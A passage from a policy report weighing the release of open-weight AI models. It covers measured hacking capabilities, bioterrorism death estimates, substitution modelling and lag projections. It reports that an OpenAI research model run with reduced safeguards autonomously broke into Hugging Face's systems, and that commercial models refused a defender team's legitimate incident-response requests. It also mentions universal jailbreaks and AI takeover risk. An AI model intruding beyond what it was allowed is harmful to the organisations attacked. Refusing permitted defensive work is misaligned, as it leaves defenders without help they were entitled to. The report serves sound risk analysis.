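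The same approach failed against Chrome, on which the researchers also spent around $100,000. They do not treat this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe from better prompts or a stronger open-weight model. However, GLM-5.3 could take over Chrome's engine in isolation but not break into the whole browser, which suggests that the protections around the engine make attacks meaningfully harder.

### Simulated company networks

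Breaking into one machine is often only the start of an attack on a company. UK AISI and CAISI tested the later stages with The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the attack, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The test network had no active defenders or defensive tools, the test did not penalize actions that would set off an alert, and the network's designers had deliberately left a route to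 the goal.

One success in ten is a rough estimate, compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%. How much a low rate would protect people depends on the attacker. In the simulation, a failed attempt uses only computing time, but in a well-run network it may alert someone. That is a serious problem for a spy who needs to get into one particular company, while a criminal who will rob any company can move on to another.

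Irregular's 13 scenarios were also simulations, based on real incidents. GLM-5.3 refused none of the 13 and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In those three, it reached protected services, moved through the network, coordinated several machines and obtained the target data. OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, but the two sets of scenarios were not identical. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reported that GLM-5.2 had done best on short, self-contained technical problems.

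Irregular benefits commercially from alarming results, but it reported ten failures along with the three successes. Like the Kimi K3 test, its results generally indicate that open-weight models can sometimes carry an attack through a simulated network, but much less reliably than the best closed models. Neither test shows how often such an attack would succeed against a security team trying to stop it.

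### What the release of GLM-5.3 added

When Z.ai published GLM-5.3, people seeking to misuse a model could already download GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. CAISI had judged the cyber capabilities of GLM-5.2 similar to those of Opus 4.6, a closed model from February 2026. GLM-5.3 was much better at building exploits than GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. How much it added for attacks across networks is harder to estimate, because Irregular and the government institutes used different simulations.

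Closed models are also substitutes, at least for a misuser who can get past their safeguards. CAISI estimates that GLM-5.3 trails the best closed models by about four months, while Barry puts the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Anthropic's safeguards held in its own tests. However, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many subjects, in closed models from xAI and Google. Those companies can still block a jailbreak once they find it, but Z.ai can't control downloaded copies of GLM-5.3.

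The biology trials measured uplift, but none of these tests did. Ament and colleagues meant to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, but they did a good deal of preparation that such a person might not manage. The need for this preparation may be a weaker barrier than the need for laboratory skill, since a skilled attacker can build the software for running the model and give copies to others, which isn't possible with laboratory skill.

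The results may also understate what an attacker could get from the model. Irregular tested the version Z.ai released, and Ament and colleagues used it through commercial providers. An attacker with the weights could train the model further for this work, as OpenAI did in biology with gpt-oss. Newer models may also be more capable. Moonshot AI planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November 2026, and the company's early benchmark figures suggest the model might be stronger than GLM-5.3 at this work.

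### The same capability in defenders' hands

Defenders look for the same flaws as attackers, and building exploits helps them because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real and worth fixing first. Fasano and colleagues report that trusted defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software when Anthropic gave them early access to Mythos Preview under Project Glasswing. The researchers acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can benefit defenders too.

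Open weights have advantages for defensive security work. A company can examine confidential code on its own machines, and no provider's filter will block its security staff's requests as malicious. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, but the AI risk specialist Papadatos calls this claim overstated. Delangue has a stake in the matter because Hugging Face hosts open models, and one company's experience can't establish whether he is right.

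Defenders can also learn from the tests. Companies usually have more flaws than they have time to repair, so they rank them by technical severity and by signs that attackers are already exploiting them. The Japanese institute proposes adding evidence of what a particular open-weight model managed to do with each flaw. A security team would first confirm which flaw the model had used, then check whether the company runs the affected version of the software and whether outsiders can reach it. The institute has not yet tested whether this improves the ranking.

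But a defender who finds a flaw still has to get the fix to users, and publishing the fix can show attackers where to look. Closed-source software has this problem too. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview built complete exploits from eight of 21 Windows patches without seeing the source code. Ament and colleagues don't say whether open-weight models will help attackers or defenders more overall. They advise software developers to keep security fixes private until release and to release them faster. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates weekly, but GLM-5.3's fastest attack on Firefox took only 12 hours.

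## Weighing the expected harm of a release against its benefits

A score of 61% on ExploitBench doesn't measure harm, so a decision-maker can't compare it directly with an open model's value to a hospital or a security team. They would first have to estimate how many people would try to misuse the model, how much more often those people would succeed with it, and how much damage a success would do. Researchers have made such estimates for epidemics and cybercrime. The estimates for epidemics differ more than tenfold, largely because of assumptions that no test of a model can check.

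### From test results to expected deaths

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the danger from one kind of attacker, a lone person or very small group who makes a virus and releases it to start an epidemic. He multiplied six quantities:

expected deaths a year = people with the means × share able to make the virus × share who get past practical obstacles × share who try in a given year × chance that a release becomes an epidemic × deaths in an epidemic

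The practical obstacles include the police and the DNA suppliers that screen their orders. An epidemic here means at least 10,000 deaths.

Righetti then supposed that, in a randomised trial, AI had raised the share of science graduates who could make an influenza virus by ten percentage points, and that a panel of security specialists had judged the attack plans graduates wrote with its help to be satisfactory. The table gives some of his central estimates, without and with such AI.

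| | People with laboratory doctorates in biology | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People with the means | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Able to make the virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

The number of people capable of such an attack rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The annual chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05%, because most of the newly capable people are not biologists and Righetti thinks they are much less likely to try. He puts the deaths in an epidemic at 2.5 million, and his estimate of expected deaths rises from 2,000 a year to 14,000. The extra 12,000 deaths come to roughly $100 billion a year at the value of a statistical life he took from the US government, about $8.75 million.

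Multiplying 1.05% by 2.5 million gives about 26,000 deaths, but Righetti reports 14,000, apparently because he ran many simulations with different values for the uncertain factors and took the median (middle) result. His 90% range, 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year, is so lopsided that the average is far above the median. If the results roughly follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the average is about four times the median, or nearly 60,000. Expected harm is an average, so the average is the figure to weigh against the benefits.

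The weakest of the six inputs is the number of people who would attempt an attack. Righetti estimated about 0.01 attempts a year per million science graduates, based on historical cases of people seeking biological weapons. If attempts were as common as attempts on the lives of US presidents, the rate would be closer to 0.1. The rate's effect also depends on graduates' ability. If only their success in the laboratory rises, to 10%, his estimate stays below 10,000 deaths a year. If only the attempt rate rises, to one per million, it stays below 33,000. If both rise by these amounts, it exceeds 100,000. A model that made such an attack look feasible might well raise both, but a laboratory trial would measure only the change in ability.

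Six specialists and five experienced forecasters reviewed the work and gave their own estimates. The median rose from 2,000 deaths a year to 8,000. They had read Righetti's reasoning first, so their rough agreement with him is only weak evidence for his estimate.

These figures do not describe any known open-weight model. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial found no rise in novices' success with mid-2025 models, let alone a rise of ten percentage points. Righetti also compared a world that has the capability with one that lacks it, so his figures do not measure the marginal risk of publishing one model's weights.

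In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) used a similar breakdown for nine kinds of cyberattack: the number of attackers, attempts per attacker each year, the chance of success and the damage per success. They first used threat reports and past cases to estimate each factor for attackers who use little or no AI. For one kind of attack, nine security experts then estimated how the factors would change if AI reached given scores on two hacking benchmarks. For the other eight, the researchers used language models to simulate experts.

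In seven of the nine cases, the AI of 2025 raised the estimated damage. No single factor accounted for most of the increase. The human experts disagreed far more about numbers of attackers and sums of money than about chances of success, and their disagreement grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. The language models tended to predict less uplift than the humans did. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions yet. But cyberattacks happen every day, so researchers can use later data to correct wrong estimates. They can't do the same in biology, because that would require waiting for enough deliberate epidemics.

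### Greenblatt's 100,000 deaths a year

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) considered models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use biological weapons. He guessed that about 100,000 more people a year would die in expectation if such models were openly available than if only closed models had this ability and good safeguards kept them from helping with bioweapons.

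His reasoning starts from COVID-19, which he says killed around 30 million people. He thought open models at this level would raise the chance of a pandemic like that by "somewhat more than 0.1%" a year. Those two numbers do not produce 100,000:

0.1% × 30 million = 30,000 deaths a year

At 30 million deaths per pandemic, the added chance would have to be about 0.33% a year to reach 100,000 expected deaths, which is a generous reading of "somewhat more than 0.1%". The total could also reach 100,000 if some pandemics were much deadlier. For example, if open models added a 0.1% chance of a pandemic that kills 30 million and a further 0.07% chance of one that kills 100 million, the expected deaths would be 30,000 plus 70,000. Greenblatt says that the risk comes largely from heavy-tailed events, and that one well-publicised attack could inspire others, but he gives no distribution. On the numbers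 he gives, events worse than COVID-19 would have to account for more than half of the expected deaths.

Anyone estimating expected harm has to decide how much weight to give extreme events that may never happen. Righetti compared several sources on the size of epidemics and found that most implied an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths. When he left out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, the averages fell to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. These largest epidemics therefore account for more than half of the expected harm, and a decision-maker who ignores them will greatly underestimate it.

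| Estimate | Assumed ability | Added chance of an epidemic each year | Typical size used | Added deaths a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Righetti | Ten points more science graduates can make influenza, with help in planning | 0.9 percentage points | 2.5 million deaths | 12,000 |
| Righetti's reviewers | The same | 0.5 points | Varied | 6,000 |
| Greenblatt | Significant help to amateurs | Somewhat more than 0.1 points | 30 million deaths, with a heavy tail | 100,000 |

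Greenblatt's estimated death toll is the largest even though he assumed the smallest rise in the chance of an epidemic. He counted only pandemics on the scale of COVID-19, while Righetti included much smaller outbreaks. Righetti's death estimates are also medians, and the two estimates would be much closer if both were averages.

Greenblatt valued each death at $1 million to $10 million, a figure that includes the wider economic damage of a pandemic. This puts the cost at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To offset that cost, open weights would have to raise economic output by about 0.1% to 1% compared with offering the same models only as a service. He doubted that they would. If only ordinary benefits counted, he would judge the release of such models harmful.

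He still thought the benefits probably outweighed the deaths, because he considered the danger of AI systems eventually taking control from humans far larger. He put the chance of this at roughly 30%, and the expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity. Open weights let researchers outside the AI companies retrain models freely and study their internal workings, which could help them make later systems safer. They also let the public see what AI can do. A fifth of humanity is about 1.6 billion people, so open weights would make up for a year's 100,000 deaths if they cut the expected toll by one part in 16,000.

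The size of the stakes makes the argument powerful but very fragile. If open weights raised the risk of takeover by the same tiny fraction, the conclusion would reverse, and Greenblatt acknowledges that they could, by helping outside researchers build more capable systems. He does not try to justify the net effect in full, and no measurement could detect a change of one part in 16,000. A reader who thinks takeover unlikely has little reason to accept the deaths, and Greenblatt grants that the same is true of a reader who expects governments and companies to handle the risk competently. He also says the benefit would be much smaller if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models.

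He would not campaign for releases that impose "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain. He also thinks people mainly worried about takeover should not campaign against these releases, though he would oppose open weights for considerably more capable models.

The estimate of 100,000 deaths a year also assumes that the model can help amateurs this much, which may not be true of a given model. When he wrote, Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 35% chance that OpenAI's o3 could do so with the best elicitation. Hong and colleagues later included o3 in their trial and found no clear benefit, which should lower that figure. If a decision-maker thinks a new open-weight model has a 10% chance of having the ability, and no downloadable model has it yet, Greenblatt's estimate implies 10,000 expected deaths a year. Once one such model is public, releasing a second adds far fewer expected deaths,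 because the 100,000 is his estimate for having any such models openly available.

### What forecasters expect

Estimates from a larger group are harder to dismiss than a single author's guess. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reported the views of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records. They estimated the chance that humans would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The institute then asked how the respondents' estimates would change under various assumptions about AI.

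| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for the year |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with two sets of safeguards | 0.4% |

One set of safeguards requires the most advanced AI models to have closed weights and protection against jailbreaks. The other requires companies that make DNA to screen their customers and orders. Together they remove about nine tenths of the added risk. The 0.4% figure is for both sets combined, so it doesn't measure how much closed weights would reduce the risk without the screening.

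The forecasts give a probability and a minimum size, so the expected number of deaths could vary widely. The safeguards lower the annual risk by 0.85 percentage points. If every such epidemic killed only the minimum of 100,000 people, that reduction would save an average of 850 lives a year. It would save about 21,000 a year if each epidemic killed 2.5 million people, as Righetti estimates, and about 255,000 with Greenblatt's figure of 30 million.

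The 1.5% is not a good estimate of today's risk, even though AI has met the condition attached to it. Most participants expected a model to match the virologists only after 2030, but o3 had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the medians also imply a higher risk when a model reaches this score on a written test than when half of all non-experts can make influenza. The experts may have assumed that a model with such a score would be just as useful in a laboratory, but the later trial did not find this.

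The institute used that trial to see how forecasters react to evidence. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict its result. The median forecast was that 27% of novices with models would complete the core tasks, but 5% did. The virologists were furthest off, with a median of 40%, and the generalist forecasters came closest, at 16%. This is a reason to be cautious about any specialist's estimate of what amateurs can do, including those in the table above, though 17 virologists are a small sample.

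Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the trial's result, 26 lowered their forecast of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The middle half of the forecasts ranged from 0.005% to 1% before the results came out, a 200-fold spread that narrowed considerably afterwards.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters what a future trial would imply for the risk of an outbreak. If 25% of novices with models succeeded, against 5% without, the median forecast rose to 0.7%. So the forecasters thought that a fivefold gain in the laboratory would roughly double the risk. A decision-maker can use this to convert a trial result into a probability, provided they remember that it is a collective judgement. Multiplying the whole risk by the uplift would give too high a figure, because the total also includes the risk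 from skilled attackers and laboratory accidents.

### What open weights are worth

Estimates of the benefits are less developed than estimates of the harm. Tse and colleagues list four kinds of benefit: outside scrutiny of AI systems, research, wider adoption and innovation, and a spread of power beyond a few countries and companies. Like harm, benefit should be measured against what people could do without the release, so someone whom a chatbot would serve equally well gains nothing from the weights.

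The Hugging Face break-in shows how open weights can help defenders. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent compromised parts of the company's production systems. The response team had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions to work out what the agent had done. The team first tried leading models through commercial interfaces, but these refused requests that contained real attack code. It finished the work on its own copy of GLM-5.2, so no outside company saw the evidence. OpenAI later identified the main cause of the intrusion as one of its internal research models, which it had been running with reduced safeguards in cyber tests.

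Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, cautions that nobody compared models under matched conditions, so it is unclear from the incident how much GLM-5.2 contributed. Defenders also do not strictly need public weights for this, because a critical company could keep a vetted private copy of a model, or a provider could set up emergency access for identified responders. However, these arrangements would have to exist before an attack, and a small organisation might never get one, whereas anyone could download GLM-5.2.

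Open weights also help safety research. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of people who use open models, notes that access to the weights lets outside researchers mount stronger attacks on a model and interpret it more thoroughly. This is part of the benefit Greenblatt is counting on. Giving trusted researchers the same access to closed models could provide much of this research benefit, but the companies would decide who took part and could withdraw permission.

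The benefits of competition are easier to measure in money. Meta reported that developers could run its Llama 3.1 405B on their own machines for about half of what OpenAI's GPT-4o cost, and that they would not have to depend on one supplier. Meta profits when others adopt its models, so it had an interest in a favorable comparison. The UK AI Security Institute, which doesn't sell models, estimated in July 2026 that one long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These estimates use advertised prices and cover only the models, and low prices help attackers as much as other users. Bengio and colleagues add that without open weights, communities in poorer regions risk being left out of AI's benefits altogether.

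A developer's view of whether a release does more good than harm is a poor guide to whether it does so for society. Commey points out that a company selling hosted access earns money from restriction whether or not the restriction protects anyone. A company that publishes weights can gain by undercutting a rival's product or setting a technical standard, while people outside the company suffer the harm from misuse. Both companies may sincerely believe their arguments for restriction or release.

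*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) argues that tools for reducing misuse also protect the benefits of open models, because they help avoid a backlash. If one open model causes a disaster, users could lose access to many harmless ones.

For models too weak to be dangerous, Bengio and colleagues think the benefits may outweigh the added risk, depending on how much risk the decision-maker will tolerate. That seems right, and most open models fall into this group. For a model with substantial dangerous capabilities, the balance also depends on who would soon have the same capabilities without that model.

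### Whom withholding delays

If a developer withholds a model, some people will get a substitute. A state or a criminal group may steal the weights, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign model. A volunteer who maintains open-source software probably has fewer options. Commey built a mathematical model of what happens when attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do.

He divides people into sophisticated attackers, defenders, and opportunists who would misuse a model only if it were easy to get. Under restriction, each sophisticated attacker or defender finds a substitute at a constant average rate, written λ and measured per year. The average wait is 1/λ, and the chance of still having no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). Publication gives everyone the model at once, so the capability it adds at time t is:

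added capability = usefulness of the model × e^(−λt)

This is Commey's Proposition 2. For illustration, he sets the rates at 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, or average waits of about 13 and 17 months. If the model is equally useful to everyone, publication adds the following shares of its full capability.

| Time after release | Sophisticated attackers | Defenders | Opportunists with no substitute |
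| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six months | 0.62 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| One year | 0.39 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Two years | 0.15 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

After a year, 61% of the sophisticated attackers would have had a substitute anyway, compared with 50% of the defenders. Publication therefore helps defenders more than it helps these attackers, but opportunists gain the most. Whether publication is good on balance depends on how many opportunists there are, how much harm they can do with the model, and how much protection the defenders produce with it.

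Proposition 1 makes a similar comparison over the whole future, giving later years less weight. At Commey's discount rate of 35% a year, restriction leaves sophisticated attackers with the equivalent of 2.09 years of access and defenders with 1.90, while immediate publication would give both 2.86. Under his assumptions, restriction gives these attackers an advantage in access if and only if their rate is higher than the defenders'.

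Proposition 3 uses a simplified version of the model, in which harm rises in proportion to attackers' capability. The faster sophisticated attackers find substitutes, the less of their harm restriction prevents, which strengthens the case for publication. At a rate of 0.95, they would get 73% of the discounted access (2.09 divided by 2.86) even if the developer withheld the AI model, so restriction could prevent only the other 27% of the harm they would do with it.

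To find where the balance tips, imagine first that these attackers could never get a substitute. Publication would then probably do worse than restriction. Let θ be the size of that disadvantage, as a fraction of all the harm the attackers would do with immediate access. With a discount rate ρ, publication becomes the better choice when:

λ / (λ + ρ) > θ

The left side is the share of access the attackers would get anyway, which is 0.73 in the example. If θ is 0.5, publication is better. If heavy misuse by opportunists raises θ to 0.8, restriction is better unless the attackers' average wait falls below about nine months. If θ is 1 or more, restriction is better however fast they find substitutes. Publication is better even if they never find a substitute when the benefits of openness are large enough to make θ zero or negative.

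### What reverses the ranking

Commey gives examples in which publication favours attackers. If defenders find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 a year and sophisticated attackers at 0.2, publication adds 0.82 of the capability to the attackers after a year and only 0.22 to the defenders. Even at the original rates, attackers gain more after a year if the model is at least 29% more useful for attack than for defence. That is a small margin, given how hard it is to compare the value of an exploit with that of a patch.

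He also compared four policies in a fuller version, in which harm rises faster than attackers' lead in capability. At his baseline values, giving selected defenders access before public release did slightly better than immediate publication with safeguards, and both did better than keeping the model closed. He then tried 2,048 combinations of values for 13 inputs. Publication with safeguards was best in 44% of them, the early-access policy in 31%, keeping the model closed in 18% and publication with minimal safeguards in 7%.

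Commey chose the ranges, so these percentages are not probabilities. When he widened the ranges, keeping the model closed was best in 32% of cases and publishing it with safeguards was best in 33%. In the quarter of the original combinations with the least misuse by opportunists, keeping the model closed was best only 2.5% of the time, compared with 38% in the quarter with the most. The benefits of openness mattered about as much as the speed of substitution. The exercise is most useful for finding out which inputs to investigate, and it cannot show which policy is best for any particular model.

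Several of Commey's assumptions are doubtful. He treats a substitute as something a person either has or lacks, and in his main case he assumes that anyone can use published weights immediately. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running Kimi K3, so many defenders could download it but not use it. He also takes the cost of a catastrophe as an input, so his model cannot determine how much weight to give the tail that dominates Greenblatt's estimate. Nobody has measured the rates of 0.95 and 0.70. Commey lists six unmeasured quantities that a real decision would need, including how long each group takes to find a substitute and how much harm opportunists would do.

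The model also fits cyber misuse better than biological misuse. Giving defenders access to a capable AI model directly reduces cyber harm because they can find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. Defenders have less to gain in biology, since knowing how to make a virus does little to protect a population from it. The attackers in Righetti's and Greenblatt's estimates are also mostly amateurs working alone, who resemble Commey's opportunists much more than his states and criminal groups. The last column of the table would matter most for an AI model that actually helped amateurs make bioweapons, and it favours restriction unless the benefits elsewhere are very large. The comparison between attackers and defenders matters more for an AI model that finds software flaws, and the case for publishing it is stronger.

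Commey's most restrictive assumption is that each group finds substitutes independently. In practice, another developer's open release is an important source of substitutes, and it reaches attackers, defenders and opportunists on the same day. When Z.ai published GLM-5.3, all three groups could download it, so a developer still withholding a similar model was no longer delaying any of them by much. The value of withholding therefore depends heavily on how soon someone else will publish an equivalent.

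## Projecting when more dangerous capabilities will be openly available

Open-weight models have so far caught up with closed ones after a delay of some months. A decision-maker can therefore use the current capabilities of closed models to estimate what open-weight models will be able to do later. The estimate takes four steps.

1. Name the capability and choose a test that would reveal it, such as building a working exploit in a given share of attempts.
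2. Find the release date of the first closed model to pass the test.
3. Add the open-closed lag, which is the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. Do this twice, with the shortest and the longest plausible lag.
4. State the result as a range of dates, and repeat the exercise whenever someone publishes a new measurement of the lag.

If no closed model has the capability yet, the decision-maker also has to forecast the date in the second step. The error in that forecast can be larger than the whole range of lags.

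### How long the lag is

The blogger yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, uses a simple definition:

lag = release date of the open-weight model − release date of the first closed model to score at least as high

An open model can lag closed models by only a few months without being nearly as good as the best one, because the lag measures how recently closed models passed its level. In June 2026, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, 3.4 months after OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level. The best closed model by then, Fable 5, scored 60.

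In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* applied the same idea to hacking. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. In a simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of just under seven months. The institute treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. In earlier internal tests, it found lags of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

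Barry put the cyber lag at six to seven months in October 2026, using Epoch AI's Cyber ECI, an index that combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks. In *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI lists its measurements of the lag in other abilities.

| Ability | Measured by | When | Lag in months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short cyber tasks | AISI | July 2026 | 4 to 5 |
| Simulated company network (GLM-5.2) | AISI | July 2026 | Just under 7 |
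| Cyber, earlier internal tests | AISI | 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| Cyber index | Barry | October 2026 | 6 to 7 |
| General ability | Epoch AI | October 2025 | About 3 |
| General ability | Epoch AI | May 2026 | About 4 |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | Epoch AI | September 2026 | About 7 |

The two cyber estimates from 2026 differ partly because they count from different dates. UK AISI counts the time between the two models' releases, while Barry counts back from October, when GLM-5.3 had already been public for well over a month. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report Epoch AI index scores of 160 for GLM-5.3, 157 for GPT-5.4 (released in March) and 162 for GPT-5.5 (released in April). Counting from August, when Z.ai published the weights, GLM-5.3 was four to six months behind, within UK AISI's range. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because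 Epoch AI's index includes some of UK AISI's own tests, and some models' scores come from only a few benchmarks.

A projection needs the release-to-release figure. Barry's figure is useful instead for estimating how old the best downloadable hacking ability is today. That figure grows by a month every month until someone publishes a better open model.

Both methods can measure a lag only after an open model has caught up. They may therefore underestimate the lag, because they leave out capabilities that no open model has matched yet, some of which may take much longer. On the other hand, UK AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so it probably underestimated their capabilities slightly and overestimated the lag.

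Older estimates show how much the lag varies between tasks. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 Epoch AI finding that it ranged from five to 22 months, and Bengio and colleagues put it at less than a year on prominent benchmarks in early 2026.

There is much less evidence about the lag in biology. One estimate comes from OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss, in which the altered model did about as well as o3 on SecureBio's tests. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and gpt-oss in August, so the lag was a little under four months. However, this estimate compares only one pair of models from one company, and o3 may not have been the first closed model to reach that level.

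The second step is also harder in biology, because nobody has shown that any closed model gives novices a large advantage in the laboratory. The projection can instead start from the date by which a developer had decided it could no longer rule out the danger. OpenAI was treating ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biology by August 2025. If open-weight models trail closed ones by four to 12 months, they would reach the same level between December 2025 and August 2026. A decision-maker in late 2026 should therefore assume that open-weight models have whatever knowledge worried OpenAI, even though how much that knowledge helps novices succeed remains uncertain.

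### A test on Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Adding UK AISI's estimated lag of four to seven months for open models gives a range from 7 August to 7 November, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in August. UK AISI had published its estimate before then, so the lag was not fitted to this case. It had also warned that the estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat Mythos Preview's jump.

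Whether the projection succeeded depends on the capability chosen in the first step. GLM-5.3 built working attacks almost as often as Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests, and Fasano and colleagues wrote that models with similar capabilities "have now arrived". But Mythos Preview scored 165 on Epoch AI's index and GLM-5.3 scored 160. By that stricter standard, no open-weight model had caught up by late October. A decision-maker who has not chosen the test beforehand could count the same release as either a success or a failure of the projection.

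The result also depends on an estimate that nobody had in April. UK AISI's measurements then suggested a lag of six to ten months, which would have given a range of October 2026 to February 2027. Defenders who planned for October would have been more than a month late. A safer range would run from the shortest lag measured on any broad test, about three months, to the longest recent one, about ten months. For Mythos Preview, that gives July 2026 to February 2027, which is less precise but would have included August.

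### Where projections go wrong

A sudden jump in capability can make the second step inaccurate. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. Someone relying on the trend would have expected a closed model this good around November 2026. Adding four to seven months for open models to catch up would have put an open equivalent between March and June 2027, but GLM-5.3 came close in August 2026.

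The jump was also hard to see at first. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was little better than GPT-5.5, and both models scored near the maximum on many existing benchmarks. The gap became clear only after testers used the stronger April version and harder benchmarks appeared.

Weak elicitation is a problem for the third step, because an open model may have caught up before testers notice. In *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, the security researcher Iozzo found that open-weight models trailed Anthropic's Opus at finding flaws in harder software, but that a good harness, the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work, closed most of the gap. 日本時事新聞 reported that the Japanese institute's first test of GLM-5.3 failed for a similar reason. Better harnesses also improve models that people have already downloaded,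 so an open model can become more dangerous without a new release.

Developers can shorten the lag through distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes the lag as a cycle in which a closed developer makes an advance and others work out how it did so, partly by distillation. The paper divides the history of language models into three eras and finds that in each new era, open models caught up with the first closed model in half the time it took in the previous era. Three eras give only two comparisons, and the choice of models and benchmarks was partly subjective, so the halving is a poor basis for predicting the next lag, but it is a reason to allow for one shorter than any yet measured.

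Restricting access to a closed model should make distillation harder, since rivals can collect fewer of its outputs. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the general public, yet Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came close to it in under five months. Z.ai had a way to improve its model other than distillation.

Z.ai made GLM-5.3 entirely through post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after building its base. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company fine-tuned GLM-5.2 without changing the architecture or training a new base model. It had the model practise in a larger and more varied set of simulated workspaces, some built by AI agents. By Z.ai's figures, the ExploitBench score rose from 24.4% to 54.4% in about two months. The company wanted the model to get better at finding flaws, but did not intend so large a gain in building exploits.

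A forecaster watching only for new base models or very large training runs would have missed this. Since GLM-5.2's weights were already public, another well-equipped group could have tried similar training without Z.ai's help. The projection should therefore consider both what developers could do with existing open models and when they might release new ones.

### What could lengthen the lag

Computing power is the most obvious constraint. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, where many leading open-weight developers are based. If progress comes to depend more on enormous training runs, those developers may fall further behind. But GLM-5.3's improvement shows that a developer can add a dangerous skill to a model it already has, so a shortage of chips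 may limit general ability more than hacking ability. The general lag grew from about three months to four while the cyber lag shrank, which fits this explanation but doesn't establish it.

Developers can also stop publishing their best models. Meta, which had published the weights of its Llama models, offered its Muse Spark model only through an interface in April 2026. Muse Spark scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's general index, about level with Opus 4.6, which was released two months earlier. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, published the same month as Muse Spark, scored 151.6, a level Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. If Meta had published Muse Spark's weights, the lag of open-weight models on this index would briefly have fallen to about two months.

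Alibaba likewise kept Qwen 3.6 Plus behind an interface, although its earlier Qwen models had been among the most popular open ones. Such decisions lengthen the lag only while every developer with a comparable model also withholds its weights. An agreement among most developers would therefore do little if a capable one did not join. A Chinese rule against publishing certain models could lengthen the lag considerably.

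Publication can also take time. Commey compared five releases: OpenAI took 264 days to publish the largest version of GPT-2 after announcing it in 2019, and Moonshot took eleven days to publish Kimi K3. The weights of the other three models came out on the day of the announcement. Even after publication, many people have to wait for hardware they can afford or for a smaller version of the model. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the frontier within a year. For a lone misuser with a home computer, this longer delay may matter more than the lag to the first open release.

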